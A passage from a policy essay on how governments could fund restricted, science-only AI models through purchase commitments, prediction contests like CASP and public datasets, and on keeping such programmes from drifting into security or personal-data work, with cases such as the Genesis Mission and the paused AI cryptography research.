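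The fund paid this out as a top-up of $3.50 on each early dose, so the company received $7 per dose. The company's share of the fund would run out after about 64 million doses, a little over two years' supply, and from then on it would receive only the capped price.

Tying the money to promised supply was important because, under a plain top-up, a company with no rivals could build a small factory and still collect the whole fund, only more slowly.

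In 2010, GSK and Pfizer each promised to supply 30 million doses a year, and both later increased their commitments. The price fell to $2.90, and a third supplier, the Serum Institute of India, qualified in 2019. By then the programme had immunised more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives.

Those figures show that the vaccine was worth buying, but not that the commitment was necessary, because nobody knows when companies would have supplied the vaccine without it. The best available comparison is with rotavirus vaccine, which GAVI bought over a similar period without a commitment. Coverage in poor countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster for pneumococcal vaccine than for rotavirus vaccine. This is encouraging, but it compares only two vaccines.

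Some activists complained that $3.50 was more than the vaccine cost to make. Kremer and colleagues accept that at least one company would probably have taken less, but calculate that offering $3.50 was still better than offering $2 if the lower price carried even a 4 percent risk that companies would refuse. The same reasoning applies to a science model whose benefits far exceed its price.

### When the technology is far from ready

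The pneumococcal vaccines were already in late-stage trials, so the money mainly had to persuade companies to build factories. A large science-only model is much further off. For a distant product, the fund also has to cover research. In the simplest version of their theory, where research is certain to succeed, Kremer and colleagues find that a company invests if

F ≥ (R − π) / β

F is the size of the fund, R is the cost of research, and π is the profit the company would make without the fund, all in today's money. β is the share of the fund the company can win in bargaining. The fund has to be $200 million if research costs $125 million, the company expects a profit of $25 million without the fund, and it can win half the fund.

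Making a purchase commitment while the product is still far from being developed has some advantages. The company doesn't yet know its production costs, so it can't exploit private knowledge of them in negotiations. The commitment can also be simpler, because it mainly has to offer enough money to get the research started.

Writing the specification is much harder. Officials may be unable to describe a useful product years in advance well enough to exclude a useless one. They also can't reliably reject the useless one later, because the buyer and the company could both gain by approving it and splitting the committed money. Kremer and colleagues therefore want the countries that use a vaccine to pay a small part of its price. A country that has to pay even a little will refuse a worthless vaccine, so none of the committed money is spent on it.

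They also warn that reserving money for later suppliers weakens the reward for being first. That is a reason to concentrate the payment on one winner if no product exists yet.

These conclusions can't be confirmed from the pneumococcal programme, because its target was close to being met. A US contract with Pfizer during the Covid-19 pandemic is a somewhat better test. The government promised to pay about $2 billion for 100 million doses only if regulators authorised the vaccine, and it signed the contract when a lot of the investment had still to be made. But vaccine makers could expect a huge market, and developers of a collider model can't.

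### Carbon removal and prizes

The payments company Stripe started Frontier in April 2022 to buy permanent carbon removal. The fund began with $925 million to spend by 2030, according to the entry on advance market commitments at doc.surf. Frontier mixes push and pull funding by paying some young companies in advance for small amounts of removal and promising to pay larger companies on delivery. By 2025 its suppliers had delivered only a small fraction of what it had ordered, so its success is still uncertain.

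Frontier's rules for buying carbon removal are a useful example for buying science AI. They require carbon to stay out of the air for more than 1,000 years, which excludes ordinary tree planting because trees can burn down. Tree planting is usually a cheaper way to remove a tonne of carbon, so it would get most of the money if Frontier paid for any tonne removed.

Prizes have a mixed record. The $10 million Ansari X Prize for private spaceflight was won in 2004, and the competing teams together spent about ten times that amount. The Google Lunar X Prize offered $20 million to the first private team to land a rover on the Moon, but it expired in 2018 without a winner. Netflix paid $1 million in 2009 for a better way to predict film ratings. The winning system met the specification exactly, but Netflix decided that using all of it wasn't worth the engineering work. User payments are meant to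 prevent this problem.

Famous prizes are a biased sample of all prizes. Liam Brunt, Josh Lerner and Tom Nicholas studied a century of prizes from the Royal Agricultural Society of England and found that the prizes attracted more inventors and improved the quality of patents, with medals mattering more than money. A government can confer prestige through medals at very little cost, but a medal would not fund a $125 million model.

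### Purchase commitments and prizes in 2025 and 2026

The UK has made the clearest recent purchase commitment for AI, though it is for chips. *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector* describes the original offer of £100 million for chips that run finished AI models and meet set performance standards. The government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) raised the offer to £150 million and promised awards that summer.

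The awards came in December. EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards £146.8 Million AI Hardware Contracts to Three Firms* (2026) names Fractile, OLIX and Lumai as the winners. The announcement did not give each company's share or a delivery timetable. Lumai's processors calculate with light, and Tech.eu's *UK backs quantum computing with £140 million in push to reindustrialise Britain* (2026) presents the purchase as a way to bring optical computing into the country's AI infrastructure. The chips will go into a £750 million research computer, which the UK government expects to start running in early 2028.

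In the vaccine scheme, a company could still qualify ten years after the launch. The UK chose its three suppliers before they delivered, so its scheme is closer to an ordinary contract for a new product. A government can also easily leave out a condition it cares about. The UK scheme is meant to build up British industry, but Raconteur points out that it doesn't require the chips to come from UK-based companies.

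In a separate British scheme, a government unit called Sovereign AI pays companies to develop AI for problems that the government sets. It originally offered up to £100 million. Wraight (2026), in *Doubleword and Arondite win first contracts under £180m Sovereign AI scheme*, puts the total at £180 million and reports that companies keep their intellectual property. The first two projects aim to strengthen defence and cut government costs, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026). A second round was due to open on 7 December.

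Renaissance Philanthropy ran a small competition for ideas for scientific datasets. Up to 25 proposals could win £500, and up to ten of those could then win £5,000 for a more developed plan. Each needed a UK partner. The prizes total at most £62,500 and reward only plans, so collecting the data requires separate funding.

None of these schemes appears to limit what a model may learn about people.

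### Three things a government could buy

| Purchase | Who checks | How a developer could game it | Could a general-purpose model win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model that reaches a test score | A laboratory with unpublished measurements | Enter many versions and keep the luckiest | Yes |
| A verified discovery | A proof checker, or laboratories that repeat the experiment | Find an easy case that fits the wording | Yes, and the discovery wouldn't reveal it |
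| Several years of access to a working service | The scientists who pay to use it | Secretly refund customers, or switch to another model after the test | Yes, and many customers would prefer it |

A developer that enters many versions of a model in a test can score well by luck. If it enters 100 equally good versions, and random error typically moves each score by one point, the highest score will be about 2.5 points too high. The buyer should therefore limit each team to one or two entries.

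A discovery is easy to check, but a funder can learn almost nothing from it about how it was made. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem since 2000, and OpenAI's general-purpose agents found one in 2026. The prize would come to little more than a dollar for each of the roughly 880,000 agent-hours the agents used, so it probably wasn't the main motive.

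Paying for access gives the developer a reason to maintain the model, and the weather agencies' experience suggests that maintenance is essential. But the scientists who pay can only judge whether the service is useful, so the test and a check on what the model has learned are still needed.

A government that wants a restricted system should probably buy the model itself, so that auditors can examine it, and then pay for several years of service.

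### Why the restriction has to be an eligibility rule

Raising the payment won't produce a restricted model if anyone may compete. Suppose a company with a general-purpose model has an 80 percent chance of passing the test within two years, while a team building a restricted model needs five years and has a 50 percent chance. The team gets paid only if it succeeds and the company fails, so its chance of payment is 10 percent. By the investment condition, it would need a promised payment of about $2 billion to justify spending $125 million. An offer that large would attract more general-purpose developers, further reducing the team's chance of payment.

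The government therefore has to exclude unrestricted entries, just as Frontier excludes trees. An auditor also has to be able to check whether an entry complies with this rule.

In 2024 the ARC Prize, a contest in which AI systems solve visual puzzles, offered $600,000 for a score of 85 percent. Entries had to run on the contest's computers without internet access, which ruled out models that companies offer only online. That December OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5 percent on a similar set of puzzles, but it used far more computing than the contest allowed and couldn't claim the money. The ban on internet access didn't restrict how systems were trained, however, and the team that won first place that year had built its entry on an open language model.

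Checking how a model was trained requires records that a developer can't convincingly produce afterwards. A government therefore can't just announce a prize and wait for entries, because teams would have to register before they start training.

### A worked commitment for an enzyme model

Suppose a government commits $600 million for a model that designs enzymes to break down long-lasting pollutants. Laboratories can test the designs, few private customers would pay for them, and the model can be trained without human text.

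| When | Payment | Condition | Maximum cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $5 million to each of three teams | Register datasets and starting weights before training | $15 million |
| Year 2 | $20 million to each of the two best teams | A small model passes a test and an audit | $40 million |
| Year 4 | $240 million to the first finalist to succeed | The full model passes a test and an audit | $240 million |
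| Years 5–9 | $9 for every $1 that laboratories pay, up to $45 million a year | The service works and passes a yearly audit | $225 million |
| Throughout | Tests, audits and a reserve | | $80 million |
| Total | | | $600 million |

For the final test, officials name 30 pollutants after the finalists have frozen their models. Each model designs ten enzymes per pollutant, and two independent laboratories test them. A model passes if it produces a working enzyme for at least 20 of the pollutants. After year 9, the winner must keep the service open for five more years and charge no more than 10 percent above its running cost, a limit much like the cap on the vaccine price.

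Whether teams would enter depends on what they expect to spend and win. This estimate assumes that the small model costs a team $25 million and the full model another $100 million. A finalist with a 60 percent chance of success and one equally good rival has a 42 percent chance of winning. The winner receives $240 million, then $50 million a year from the government and laboratories together. Running the service costs $15 million a year, so the package is worth about $373 million on the day of delivery. In year 2, a finalist's chance of winning it is worth $129 million, more than the $100 million still to be spent.

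A team with a 60 percent chance of becoming a finalist values entry at about $30 million, only about $5 million more than it costs. If teams saw a 20 percent chance that the government would not make the last two payments as promised, the value of entering would fall to about $17 million and they would stay out. The government should therefore lock away $465 million at the start. If nobody has passed by year 7, the money should go to an independent science foundation, so that the ministry gains nothing by failing a good model.

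The disqualification rule could remove a team if auditors find unregistered starting weights, an unlogged training run, or training data that include human writing or the output of a model trained on it. If a few such records got in by accident, the team could retrain from its last clean copy. A winner that broke the rule would repay the $240 million, and the runner-up could claim the prize if its model passed. The team could appeal once to an independent panel, and nobody could change the rule after registration.

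The provision for accidents is necessary because many entries in enzyme databases include notes that biologists wrote. Auditors should also certify each stage as they finish it. Otherwise a developer could lose everything in year 4 over a dataset that officials had seen in year 1.

The audit can deter cheating without catching every cheat. Suppose secretly using a general-purpose model would raise a finalist's chance of winning from 42 to 70 percent. Cheating would no longer improve the finalist's chances once auditors caught at least 40 percent of cheats, since 60 percent of 70 is 42. They would need to catch more if cheating also saved the team money. The same auditors should look for refunds to laboratories, because a supplier that receives $10 for every $1 a customer spends could easily refund the dollar.

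Under the purchase commitment, the government spends at most $135 million if both finalists fail. If it instead paid the same three teams and two finalists directly, it would spend about $355 million whether or not they succeeded, plus $75 million to run a model if one did succeed. With an 84 percent chance that at least one finalist succeeds, the commitment costs about $525 million on average and direct funding about $420 million. The difference of about $105 million pays developers for taking on the risk of failure. A government that already has a capable laboratory would do better to fund it directly, while one that can't tell which teams are good may find the commitment worth the extra cost.

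## Running prediction competitions and supplying public data

In a blind prediction competition, entrants predict measurements that scientists have made but not yet published. A competition costs a government far less than a purchase commitment, because the organisers pay only for a fair test and the entrants fund their own work. The best-known example is the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), which helped produce AlphaFold. AlphaFold is the most famous science-only AI, trained on protein sequences and structures instead of human writing. But it depended on a public archive that would cost billions of dollars to replace, and contests in fields without such an archive have achieved much less.

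### How CASP works

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Measuring the shape can take a laboratory months or years. Every two years since 1994, teams in the CASP competition have tried to predict proteins' shapes from the order of their amino acids.

The organisers first ask laboratories for structures they have just solved or are about to solve. The laboratories keep the results out of papers, preprints and conference talks until teams have submitted their predictions. CASP (2026) bars assessors from entering the parts of the contest they judge, and entrants may not contact them. Teams that want to speak at the closing conference must describe their methods in writing, which helps good ideas spread.

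The main score for a single protein is the global distance test (GDT). A computer lays the prediction over the measured structure and checks how far each amino acid is from its correct position:

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

P₁ is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of the right place, P₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. A prediction with 50, 70, 90 and 98 percent within the four distances scores 77. The score gives some credit for a roughly correct shape, and one badly placed section has a limited effect on it. A score of about 90 is close to what you would get by comparing the structures from two separate experiments on the same protein.

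Between 2006 and 2016, teams made little progress on the hardest proteins, which have no known relative to use as a template, and the best team's median score stayed at about 40 or lower. DeepMind's first AlphaFold scored about 59 on these proteins in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 scored 87 in 2020. AlphaFold 2's median score across all proteins was 92.4, and CASP announced that the problem was largely solved for single proteins.

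Both versions of AlphaFold compared each protein with related proteins from other species. If two positions tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein. The 2018 version predicted the distances between pairs of amino acids, and a separate step searched for a shape that fitted them. AlphaFold 2 predicted the positions of the atoms directly, so DeepMind could train the whole system to get the final shape right.

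### The archive, the company and the contest

The Protein Data Bank is a free public archive of measured structures, which opened in 1971 with seven entries. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on about 170,000 of its structures. *Impact*, published by RCSB PDB, which runs the US part of the archive, assumes that remeasuring a structure would cost $100,000 on average. At that price, replacing AlphaFold 2's training structures would cost about $17 billion. A 2017 study put the replacement cost of the whole archive at $12 billion, and RCSB PDB now estimates more than $23 billion. Laboratories measured the proteins with government money for their own research, not to train an AI, and shared the results.

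The best evidence of how much the data mattered comes from RNA, a chemical relative of DNA that also folds into shapes. CASP added RNA structures in 2022, hoping that the methods that worked for proteins would also work for RNA. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2026), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, report that in 2024 AI still did no better on RNA than older methods, and almost all predictions were poor when no related structure was known. They attribute this mainly to the shortage of data, though RNA may also be harder to predict. In July 2025 the archive held 205,316 structures of proteins alone and 4,719 of DNA or RNA alone, according to RCSB PDB (2025).

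General-purpose AI depends on the same data. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested AI coding agents on predicting protein structures. The agents did reasonably well when they could search databases of sequences and structures, but their accuracy fell sharply when they couldn't.

DeepMind's main contribution was probably its staff. DeepMind says training AlphaFold 2 took the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics chips for a few weeks. Three weeks would cost about $100,000 to $200,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Salaries must have cost far more, though DeepMind's total spending is unconfirmed. Employing twenty people for four years at $500,000 each per year would cost $40 million, about the budget of a focused research organisation.

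The CASP contest gave DeepMind a reason to choose protein structure prediction. Sosnick (2023) lists three features of the problem that attracted Demis Hassabis: a huge number of possible answers to search, more than 100,000 public structures to learn from, and an easy way to measure success. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, told Scientific American (*DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*) that DeepMind wanted a problem where it could prove success "in a clean way" to itself as well as to the world.

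AlphaFold would almost certainly not have worked without the archive, because no company would have spent $17 billion on measurements first. If DeepMind had not built AlphaFold, a similar system would probably have arrived a few years later. DeepMind's rivals were far behind in 2020, when AlphaFold 2's typical error was about 1 ångström and the next-best team's was 2.8. But a university group led by David Baker came fairly close within a year, after DeepMind had outlined its method.

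It is harder to say what would have happened without CASP. DeepMind could have tested its model on newly released structures, so the contest wasn't technically necessary. But DeepMind might have picked another problem, and biologists would have had less reason to believe a score the company had calculated itself. A government that wants to copy this success should therefore check first that the data exist, because it can set up a contest fairly quickly, but building an archive takes decades.

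### What happened after 2020

In 2022 teams made a similar leap in predicting how several proteins fit together. Progress then slowed. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that predictions for single proteins barely improved in 2024, mostly because they already matched experiments about as closely as experimental error allows.

Other problems are still far from solved. In the 2024 tests on drug-like molecules, AlphaFold 3 placed the molecules on their target proteins with a median error of just over 1 ångström. Predictions of how tightly the molecules bind were much less accurate. The rank correlation was 0.42, which means the method picked the tighter binder of two molecules about 71 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Giving teams the measured structures did not improve these predictions.

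For 2026 CASP's organisers concentrated on harder problems, including antibodies, RNA and proteins that change shape. They told laboratories that a structure AlphaFold 3 could predict well was probably too easy to include. The results came out around the conference in Rome at the end of November. Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* that a team from Nankai University and the Tianjin supercomputing centre won several categories, including complexes of antibodies with their targets. The team ran several prediction programs and selected the best structures. The rankings only compare teams with each other, so it is not yet clear how much closer the predictions came to experimental results.

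The contest nearly ran out of money before that round. *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), records a grant of $638,990 for the 2024 financial year and an end date of 31 May 2025. In July 2025, CASP's *Message Board* (2025) announced a one-time gift from Google DeepMind to cover the gap until CASP found longer-term funding. CASP's website still names the NIH as its sponsor, but it is unconfirmed whether the grant was renewed. The gift came without conditions and the assessors are independent, but it is awkward for a contest to depend on the company whose models the other entrants are trying to beat. A government could prevent this for under $1 million a year.

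The Protein Data Bank's funding is more secure. Rutgers' *As the Protein Data Bank Thrives, Its Funding Is Renewed* reports that the National Science Foundation, the Department of Energy and three NIH institutes awarded $49.4 million to the US part of the archive. The previous award, for 2019 to 2023, was $34.3 million. If the new one also lasts five years, it comes to about $10 million a year, or 0.04 percent of the archive's estimated replacement cost. Partners in Europe and Asia fund their own parts.

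Scientific American reported in August 2026 that DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team, and that AlphaFold had brought Google prestige but little direct revenue. The public prediction server is still running, and so is the database of more than 200 million predicted structures that DeepMind maintains with EMBL, a European public laboratory. Outside groups have also built their own versions of AlphaFold 3. Researchers therefore don't depend on the original team, but a government can't assume that a company will maintain its model after winning the contest.

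### Why most other contests have not produced a leap

| Contest | What entrants predict | Data for training | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASP, single proteins | A protein's shape | About 170,000 structures by 2020 | Largely overcome in 2020 |
| CASP, RNA | An RNA molecule's shape | A few thousand structures | Too little data |
| CACHE | Which molecules bind to a protein | Often none for the chosen protein | Too little data, and slow tests |
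| ECMWF's AI Weather Quest | Weather three to four weeks ahead | Decades of global records | The atmosphere is chaotic |
| Crystal structure blind tests | How molecules pack into a crystal | Over a million structures, many under licence | Few test cases, and tiny energy differences |
| Arc Institute's Virtual Cell Challenge | How cells react when a gene is turned down | New datasets, from few kinds of cell | Results vary between cells, and scoring is difficult |

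CACHE tests computer methods for finding new drugs. Teams choose molecules from commercial catalogues, and the organisers buy them and test them in the laboratory. The first target was part of a protein linked to Parkinson's disease, for which nobody had published a binding molecule. Of the 1,955 molecules that 23 teams chose, 73 appeared to bind. Further tests confirmed seven families of molecules, all of which bound fairly weakly. Successful teams used very different methods, so the result didn't point to a single approach for everyone to develop.

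The AI Weather Quest began in 2025, and entrants submit new forecasts every week. Nobody can leak the answers, because the weather hasn't happened yet. Entrants also have good training data in ERA5, a public archive comparable to the Protein Data Bank. But small disturbances in the atmosphere grow so quickly that even an excellent method can predict only a little at the longer range the contest covers. The big improvement in AI forecasting came earlier, for forecasts up to about ten days ahead, with a shared test whose answers were already public. A good archive can therefore be enough without a blind contest, if other scientists can check the results soon afterwards.

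The crystal tests, which began in 1999, have a different weakness. The most recent had only seven compounds, so organisers can hardly tell a good method from a lucky one. Many teams succeeded with a small pesticide molecule, but few did with the most complicated cases.

Some contests also end before they can achieve much. Kryshtafovych and colleagues note that D3R, an earlier contest on drug binding, is no longer active.

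### Designing a contest for restricted models

The organisers should keep the task and the scoring method the same for several rounds, so that teams can plan years of work around them. They also need to correct for differences in difficulty between rounds. CASP's assessor suspected that part of the 2024 gain on protein complexes came from easier targets. Organisers can correct for this by running an old, unchanged model on every new set of targets. If the old model's score rises by five points and the best team's rises by eight, only about three points are likely to be real progress.

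A contest also needs enough new measurements. If a method works half the time, its measured success rate will typically be off by about 18 percentage points with 8 targets, but by only 5 points with 100. CASP lost one source of targets when the NIH closed the Protein Structure Initiative, a programme that solved structures in bulk. According to Scientific American's *Two 'Big Science' NIH Programs Get the Ax*, advisers thought the programme had succeeded but run its course. A government that funds a contest should pay for some of the measurements directly rather than rely entirely on donations.

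Companies may be able to supply more data. Prabhakar and Ramzanali (2025), in *America Needs Better AI Ambitions*, note that drug companies hold huge amounts of data from past trials and rarely share it. These companies may be more willing to lend data for a test than to give it away for training. For example, two drug companies provided 228 measured complexes for CASP's 2024 round.

Hiding the answers doesn't guarantee that the test is new to the model. Many of the drug-like molecules in that round contained pieces already in the public archive, and another study found that accuracy drops sharply on unfamiliar complexes. Organisers should therefore report separate scores for targets that resemble published data and targets that don't.

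They should also ask for the model itself and run it on an isolated computer after the deadline. This stops an AI agent from searching the web for a leaked result and people from quietly correcting its answers. CASP helped try something similar in 2025 on Kaggle, a website for data contests, where teams submitted programs for predicting RNA structures instead of the predictions.

None of this keeps out general-purpose models, and CASP is open to everyone. A government could add a restricted category in which teams register their training data and starting weights before training, as in the enzyme commitment. A distance score suits this category because it doesn't reward a model for pleasing human judges. Scoring both categories on the same targets would show roughly how much the restriction reduces accuracy, although the teams would differ in skill and computing power.

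### What a contest costs and what it can start

At the 2024 rate, a two-year round of CASP costs the NIH about $1.3 million, so sixteen rounds would have cost roughly $20 million. That excludes the measurements and the work of the entrants and assessors. Measuring the 101 targets used in 2024 would have cost about $10 million at $100,000 each, but other funders had already paid for that. In a field where laboratories aren't already making suitable measurements, the contest's budget would have to cover them.

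Funding prediction competitions can still be a very good investment. Google says that more than 2 million researchers in 190 countries have used AlphaFold. A government could run ten contests of five rounds each for about $64 million, excluding the cost of measurements. That is around half the earlier cost estimate for the biology-sized model. Most contests would probably not lead to a major advance, but one success on AlphaFold's scale would easily justify funding the rest.

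Creating the data is a much bigger commitment. Two Google DeepMind employees, writing for Renaissance Philanthropy, call for equivalents of the Protein Data Bank in genomics, materials science and climate research. At $100,000 per structure, 100,000 new RNA structures would cost $10 billion. OpenBind, the British project on drug binding, plans 500,000 measurements. These would cost $50 billion at that price, so the plan depends on automation making each one much cheaper. Where no large archive exists, a government should first pay for cheaper ways of measuring, then start the contest once laboratories can produce a regular supply of new results.

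## Keeping a science programme to science

A contest tests a model once, but a programme that builds and maintains one may run for decades, and people will keep finding other uses for it. Mission creep is the gradual spread of a programme to purposes outside its original remit. To outsiders, a programme that has spread this way can look the same as one whose mandate was always broad. Somebody needs to enforce the rules if the programme has broken them, but the government has to rewrite them if they always allowed the new work.

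### What the Genesis Mission added

The US Genesis Mission may look like mission creep. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission*, published in July 2026, lists 33 challenges, including designing nuclear and conventional weapon components, tracing nuclear debris to its source, detecting biological threats, and training AI on veterans' health records. Nine of the challenges are about security threats and four are about health.

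The original order named six priority fields: advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information science and semiconductors. Neither weapons nor medicine is among them. But the Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) also says the mission will strengthen national security, and it lists "national security sites" among the resources to be used. Other agencies may propose challenges, and the energy secretary updates the list every year to reflect "emerging national needs" and the administration's priorities, so the rules would allow almost any addition.

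The programme also included weapons work early on. The first list, in February 2026, had 26 challenges, and NEI Magazine counted three on nuclear weapons and deterrence. Two more dealt with nuclear emergencies and the spread of nuclear materials. The July list kept versions of all five and added conventional weapons, biological threats, software security and "space superiority". So the nuclear weapons work came from a broad mandate.

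Health is closer to mission creep, because the February list in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* included no health challenge. But the veterans' project is older than the mission. The Department of Veterans Affairs and the Department of Energy have worked together since 2016, and a secure part of Oak Ridge National Laboratory holds copies of the clinical records. Researchers there have trained models on 1.7 trillion tokens of clinical text, about a fifth as many as Evo 2 was trained on. The project aims to predict which veterans are at risk of suicide, homelessness or chronic disease.

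A ban on data about people and a ban on military work would exclude different projects.

| Genesis project | Data | Allowed under a ban on data about people? | Allowed under a ban on military work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing nuclear debris | Radiation and material measurements, simulations | Yes | No, because it supports nuclear deterrence |
| Designing weapon parts | Simulations and tests, with AI agents to run them | The physics models, but probably not the agents | No |
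| Detecting biological threats | Genetic sequences, clinical records and public reports | Only the part that uses sequences | Partly |
| Detecting secret nuclear programmes | Intelligence, satellite images and public sources | No | Doubtful |
| Predicting veterans' health | Medical records and genomes | No | Yes |

A government that objects to weapons work has to forbid it separately, because a model that designs bomb casings could satisfy every data clause in a science-only contract. Those clauses can also exclude beneficial work, since a model that helps to prevent suicides would break the most basic one.

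### The Alan Turing Institute and ECMWF

The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, opened in 2015 and worked with defence and intelligence agencies from early on. Its 2023 strategy prioritised health, the environment, and defence and national security. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wrote to the institute asking it to put defence and national security at the centre of its work, and warned that the government could review its funding. The chief executive announced her resignation that September.

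The Alan Turing Institute is legally an independent charity, so Kyle could not order the change. He didn't need to, because the institute depended on a public grant of £100 million over five years. By October 2026, the institute's *Vacancy Search Results* listed its mission areas as the environment, sustainability, defence and national security, and fundamental AI research, and no longer included health. The institute was also hiring a senior scientist to work on "sovereign language modelling".

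The change has not obviously damaged the institute. Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reports that an academic review found it on the right trajectory after a turbulent period. The institute was never limited to science and already had defence as a priority, so this was a shift within a broad mandate. But a science-only programme with the same kind of funding would be just as easy to redirect.

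ECMWF, the European weather centre, has kept to a narrow purpose since its founding treaty took effect in 1975. Its member states later widened that purpose to include monitoring the environment, but the change took about five years to come into force because the states had to ratify it. ECMWF still works on the atmosphere and closely related systems.

The treaty is probably not the only reason ECMWF has kept to its limits. Armed forces need weather forecasts, but ordinary forecasts from their national weather services serve them well, so they have little reason to ask ECMWF to change its work. CERN, whose treaty rules out military work, has also kept to its limits, but its field has few direct uses in weapons. Neither case shows that a treaty could restrain a government that badly wanted something the institution could build.

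### Where the pressure comes from

Security is an effective argument in a budget debate. *UK Budget 2026* (Chapman, 2026) describes £700 million of British AI investment that the government presented as strengthening cyber security and sovereignty. The US nuclear weapons agency received 43 percent of the money that Congress added for AI in July 2025. A laboratory director who sees this will describe the next proposal in terms of security, and the laboratory may then have to do security work.

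Scientific results also have unplanned military uses. The Department of Energy, in its weapons challenge, identifies large metal castings and forgings as a bottleneck. A model that predicts how molten metal cools would work equally well for weapons parts and power station turbines. Weapons laboratories also do scientific work. Horwath (2026), in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*, reports that two of them will lead 13 projects in areas such as fusion, nuclear fuel and critical minerals. When the same people and computers serve both purposes, moving a model from one to the other takes little effort.

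The pressure to add human language comes mainly from researchers, who want systems they can talk to. The February challenge on quantum algorithms suggests that AI could turn problem descriptions "in natural language" into programs for a quantum computer. This would make quantum computers much easier to use, but it would require a model that can interpret what people mean. A programme could keep its science model separate by having a general-purpose assistant enter each request in a fixed form, which the science model then reads. The assistant would still have to interpret the request, so a specialist should check the form.

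Medical research uses personal data for good reasons. The July challenge on chronic disease would link genes, chemical exposures and health records, because researchers can't find out what makes children ill without data on children. The childhood cancer project would use family health records and insurance claims. Officials often respond to such plans with privacy rules, which address a different problem. The proposal for the cancer project includes federated learning, which protects patients by training a shared model without collecting all the records in one place, but the model would still learn about them.

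Finally, suppliers mostly sell general-purpose models. Agents appear throughout the July list, including in manufacturing, weapon design and space missions. These projects need help setting up simulations and sorting the results, and a general-purpose agent is the easiest to buy, even though few of the projects need a model that understands people.

### The request to pause cryptography research

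Pure mathematics seems mostly safe from these problems, since a proof contains no personal data and has no obvious military customer. Encryption is the exception, because its security depends on certain mathematical problems being hard to solve.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, and an attack that weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. Neither attack affected systems in use. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google then told the US National Security Agency (NSA) about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The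 administration asked them to pause.

The request became public in December. Unnamed sources told Reuters that all three companies had paused such research, Anthropic in October and Google in November (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, reprinted by Geo News, 2026). VandeHei says it is unclear whether all three did. The NSA is also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work, let the agency see important findings first, and limit what customers can do with commercial models. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements.

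OpenAI and Anthropic replied in a joint statement on 5 December. Anthropic (2026) says that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, "have always existed", and pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies had reported them promptly and were consulting the government on what to disclose and when. They defended the research, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They have restricted their models' ability to find more, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that they will not publish their methods. But according to the Chinese news site DoNews, they also warned in the statement that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

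OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide how such work is done. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign companies could do the same research: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

Anthropic's pause had lasted nearly two months, and by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. If that gap applies to cryptography, the pause had already used up about two thirds of the lead. Some delay is still reasonable, because publishing an attack before banks and websites can change their systems would be reckless.

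A science-only prover would face the same problem, because a weakness in a cipher is equally useful to spies whether or not the system that found it understands people. A national laboratory would also find it harder than a company would to refuse such a request from its government. The clearance rule would be even worse for an international centre. One of Reuters' sources said that some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work if it were classified.

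A public mathematics programme should agree on a procedure for handling dangerous results before it finds any. For example, it could report a dangerous result to a named agency and publish it after 90 days unless a judge grants an extension. It could also exclude code-breaking, although a general result about prime numbers or lattices could still help break codes.

### The case for including security work

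Supporters of the Genesis Mission would deny that security work distorts it. Brandon Williams, who runs the US nuclear weapons agency, says in Control Design's *Energy Department announces 26 Genesis Mission science and technology challenges* that AI will help modernise the nuclear deterrent and protect critical infrastructure. Some of the security projects have obvious public benefits. A country is less likely to give terrorists a nuclear bomb if investigators can trace the debris back to it, and early detection of a new pathogen would save lives whether it came from a laboratory or an animal.

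Security money may also keep the science going, and a programme that refused it might be more strictly scientific but much smaller. ASCI, which was set up to simulate nuclear weapons, paid for computing methods that scientists still use. The US defence department's planned contribution to the Genesis Mission for 2027 is nearly three times the ceiling that a Senate committee proposed for the Department of Energy's own Genesis work.

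This argument is strongest for shared equipment, such as computers and X-ray sources. It is weaker for models, because money for weapon design doesn't pay for a genome model. A funder that provides most of a programme's money can also change the programme's priorities, as the Turing Institute found.

Secrecy is the most serious problem for a restricted programme. Outside auditors can check a collider model's training data and publish what they find. If the model moves into a classified project, only people with security clearances can inspect it, and they may not be allowed to report what they find. The public would then have to trust the government that the model had not been trained on data about people. Security work is legitimate, but it should have its own budget, staff and copy of the model, and nothing from that copy should return to the civilian one.

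### Which safeguards last

| Safeguard | Who could waive it | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose clause | All member states under a treaty like CERN's; the president alone under an executive order | Good in treaties; the Genesis list gained four health challenges in its first eight months without a change to the order |
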